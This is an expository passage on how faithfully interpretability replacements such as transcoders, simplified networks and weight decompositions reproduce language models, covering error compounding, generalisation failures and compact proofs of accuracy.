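To study a single prompt closely, Ameisen and colleagues use a *local replacement model*. They fix the attention patterns and the factors that rescale activations at their values from the original run, and add an *error term*, *y* − *ŷ*, for each layer and token. The local model then reproduces the original's output exactly, because *ŷ* + (*y* − *ŷ*) = *y*. The match would be just as exact if every feature were switched off, because the error terms would then contain the MLPs' entire output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the match holds only on the given input, because the error terms are specific to it.

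A better indication is the *replacement score*, the fraction of influence from the input tokens to the output that passes only through features rather than error terms. On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61, and a set of ordinary transcoders scored 0.37. Later gains have been modest. The design in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) scored 0.04 higher on average over 100 prompts than a similar design that gives each layer a fixed number of active features.

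An average can hide complete failures on individual prompts. When a prompt asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in scrambled letters, the model refused, but nearly everything active on the scrambled text was an error term, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what led to the refusal. Fixing the attention patterns also leaves some steps unexplained. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the analysis traced the answer "B" to a feature for the correct option, but couldn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct.

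They also made the same changes to activations in the local model and the original, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The differences grew considerably over later layers. Two models that agree exactly on a prompt can therefore disagree soon after an intervention.

### How errors combine

Suppose 10 parts work one after another. Each description adds an error of up to 0.01, and each later part multiplies any error it receives by at most *L*. After *k* parts, the total error is at most

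0.01 × (1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*ᵏ⁻¹).

| Parts replaced | *L* = 0.5 | *L* = 1 | *L* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.019 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.10 | 10.23 |

When *L* = 2, the first part's error alone can grow to 0.01 × 2⁹ = 5.12, half the total, so the earliest descriptions need to be the most accurate. Sensitivity matters as much as the size of each error, as it did in Courtois's analysis of nearly separate groups. These figures are upper bounds, and real errors may partly cancel.

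Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, measured the combined effect of inserting transcoders in a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model. They trained a transcoder for each MLP separately and recorded the rise in *loss*, the average penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability. The original model's loss was 2.71. Inserting one transcoder at a time raised it by 0.13 to 0.19, and inserting all four raised it by 0.56 to 0.99. Four separate rises would total 0.52 to 0.76, so inserting the transcoders together raised the loss somewhat more than the separate rises combined.

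One remedy is to train the four transcoders together. Bushnaq and colleagues did this in two ways, either giving each transcoder the original model's activations or letting it receive the errors of the earlier ones.

| Inputs in training | Lowest rise in loss with the same kind of input | Rise in loss with the other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.18 | about 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Activations with earlier errors | 0.32 | about 1.6 to 2.2 |

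The transcoders in the second row had learned to correct one another's errors as well as to imitate their own layers. Such a transcoder can replace its MLP in one context but not in others, so the two are far from contextually equivalent.

The number of replaced layers matters similarly in image models. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that performance stayed close to the original when transcoders replaced only late layers, but fell when they replaced every layer for every part of the image.

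### Replacements made from the network's own parts

Bushnaq and colleagues' own method splits a model's weights into pieces, and a second network predicts which pieces are needed to process each token. Dan Braun and colleagues had already split up the weights of toy models, but this method covers a whole language model, including attention, which transcoders don't cover. Bushnaq and colleagues split the model's 24 matrices (leaving out those that convert tokens to activations and back) into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 ended up in use, with an average of 205 for each token.

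A small rise in loss can represent a large part of what a model has learned. When the model was run with only the pieces predicted to matter, its loss was 2.94, which is 0.23 above the original. The original had already reached 2.94 after 11.8% of its training. Even with every piece included, the sum differs slightly from the original, and the loss of 2.72 corresponds to 82.4% of the training.

When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced only the MLPs, this method raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42, regardless of which kind of input the pieces received. The increase was also in this range when they replaced one layer at a time. The best transcoders raised the loss less under the conditions they were trained for, but much more under others. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute their method's stability partly to the pieces still running through the network's original architecture.

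Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons in each MLP, typically a few dozen for each token, and added a trained linear correction. Across several models, this kept predictions closer to those of the original model than transcoders did, although it reproduced the MLPs' outputs less accurately. Much of what a transcoder learns may therefore make it a more accurate copy of the MLP without affecting the model's behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons worse on both measures, but they did not use the correction.

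Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. In the later layers of most of the models they tested, such features accounted for about half or more of all feature activity. These features were also the most likely to reappear when training started from different random weights. Transcoders still did better than single neurons on very specific concepts. For common two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature really responded to the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while single neurons almost never did. A reader looking for a particular phrase would therefore learn more from the transcoder, even though the neurons made the more faithful replacement.

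### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

A replacement can match the original on familiar inputs but fail on new ones. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with small transformers that learned to close brackets. For example, the correct closing bracket after "{ [" is "]". The training sequences used 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep.

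The networks' second layer finds the most recent open bracket by comparing lists of 32 numbers, one list for each position. Friedman and colleagues recorded these lists for 1,000 training sequences and kept only the few directions in which they varied most. With only four directions left, the simplified network made almost the same predictions as the original on new sequences whose arrangements of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On unfamiliar arrangements, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified network often disagreed with it.

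Another simplification made the second layer attend only to the single best match. The resulting network agreed with the original except on sequences nested more deeply than those in training, where it was slightly more accurate. Someone would have underestimated the original's accuracy by studying the first simplified network and overestimated it by studying the second.

Friedman and colleagues also trained larger networks to predict the next character in Java code. The simplified versions were again less faithful on more deeply nested code and on code in other programming languages.

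Discarding the directions with the least variation is risky because a network may still use them. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. With only two dimensions kept, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to do better than chance on the hard one.

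All these networks were small. For larger ones, Ameisen and colleagues warn that a transcoder with no error on its training data could still have learned a different function from the original, and could therefore fail on unusual inputs.

### Proofs of accuracy

The results so far come from samples of inputs, which can miss cases where a description fails. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues instead used descriptions to prove a minimum accuracy over all inputs. They studied one-layer transformers without MLPs that return the largest number in a list.

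Suppose the lists contain four numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 lists, and running the network on every one would be a valid but very long proof. A description offers a shorter route: the network attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. In a simplified network, the proof could go as follows:

1. Each number has a fixed attention score, and on the lists in question the largest number's score is at least 5 above the others. It then receives at least 1/(1 + 3*e*⁻⁵), or 98%, of the attention.
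2. By itself, the largest number would give the right answer a lead of at least 1 over any wrong answer.
3. No other number, by itself, would put a wrong answer ahead by more than 20.
4. The right answer therefore leads by at least 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.58, so the network is correct on all these lists.

Someone checking this proof needs only 64 attention scores and 64 × 64 = 4,096 output scores.

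The description gives no pattern for the effects of the smaller numbers, so in the third step the proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all favour the same wrong answer as strongly as possible. If the limit were 60 instead of 20, the guaranteed lead would be 0.98 − 1.2 = −0.22 and the proof would fail, even if the network got every list right. Any list for which the proof fails counts as a mistake, so the guaranteed accuracy can be well below the true accuracy.

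*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, which Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) also used. A *verifier* program takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation, and returns a minimum accuracy. Because the verifier uses the actual weights, a poor explanation should produce a weak guarantee rather than a false one.

Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that better understanding leads to shorter proofs, and that the strength of the guarantee can be used to grade the explanation. But they could do little to shorten the part of the proof about what the head writes to the output. They identified "compounding structureless errors" as a key obstacle. A proof must allow for the worst case of each small error that has no pattern, and the resulting error bounds can grow from step to step, as in the table for *L* = 2. They suggested that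 researchers might settle for estimates of what typically happens.

Removing pieces of a network can do far more damage in the worst case than in a typical case. Bushnaq and colleagues designed their method so that the pieces not needed for a given token can be removed in any combination. When they partly removed such pieces at random, the loss rose only from 2.71 to 2.84. They then used a search algorithm to look for the most harmful combination. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25.3 after 160. A proof that covered every combination would have to allow for a divergence of at least 25.3.
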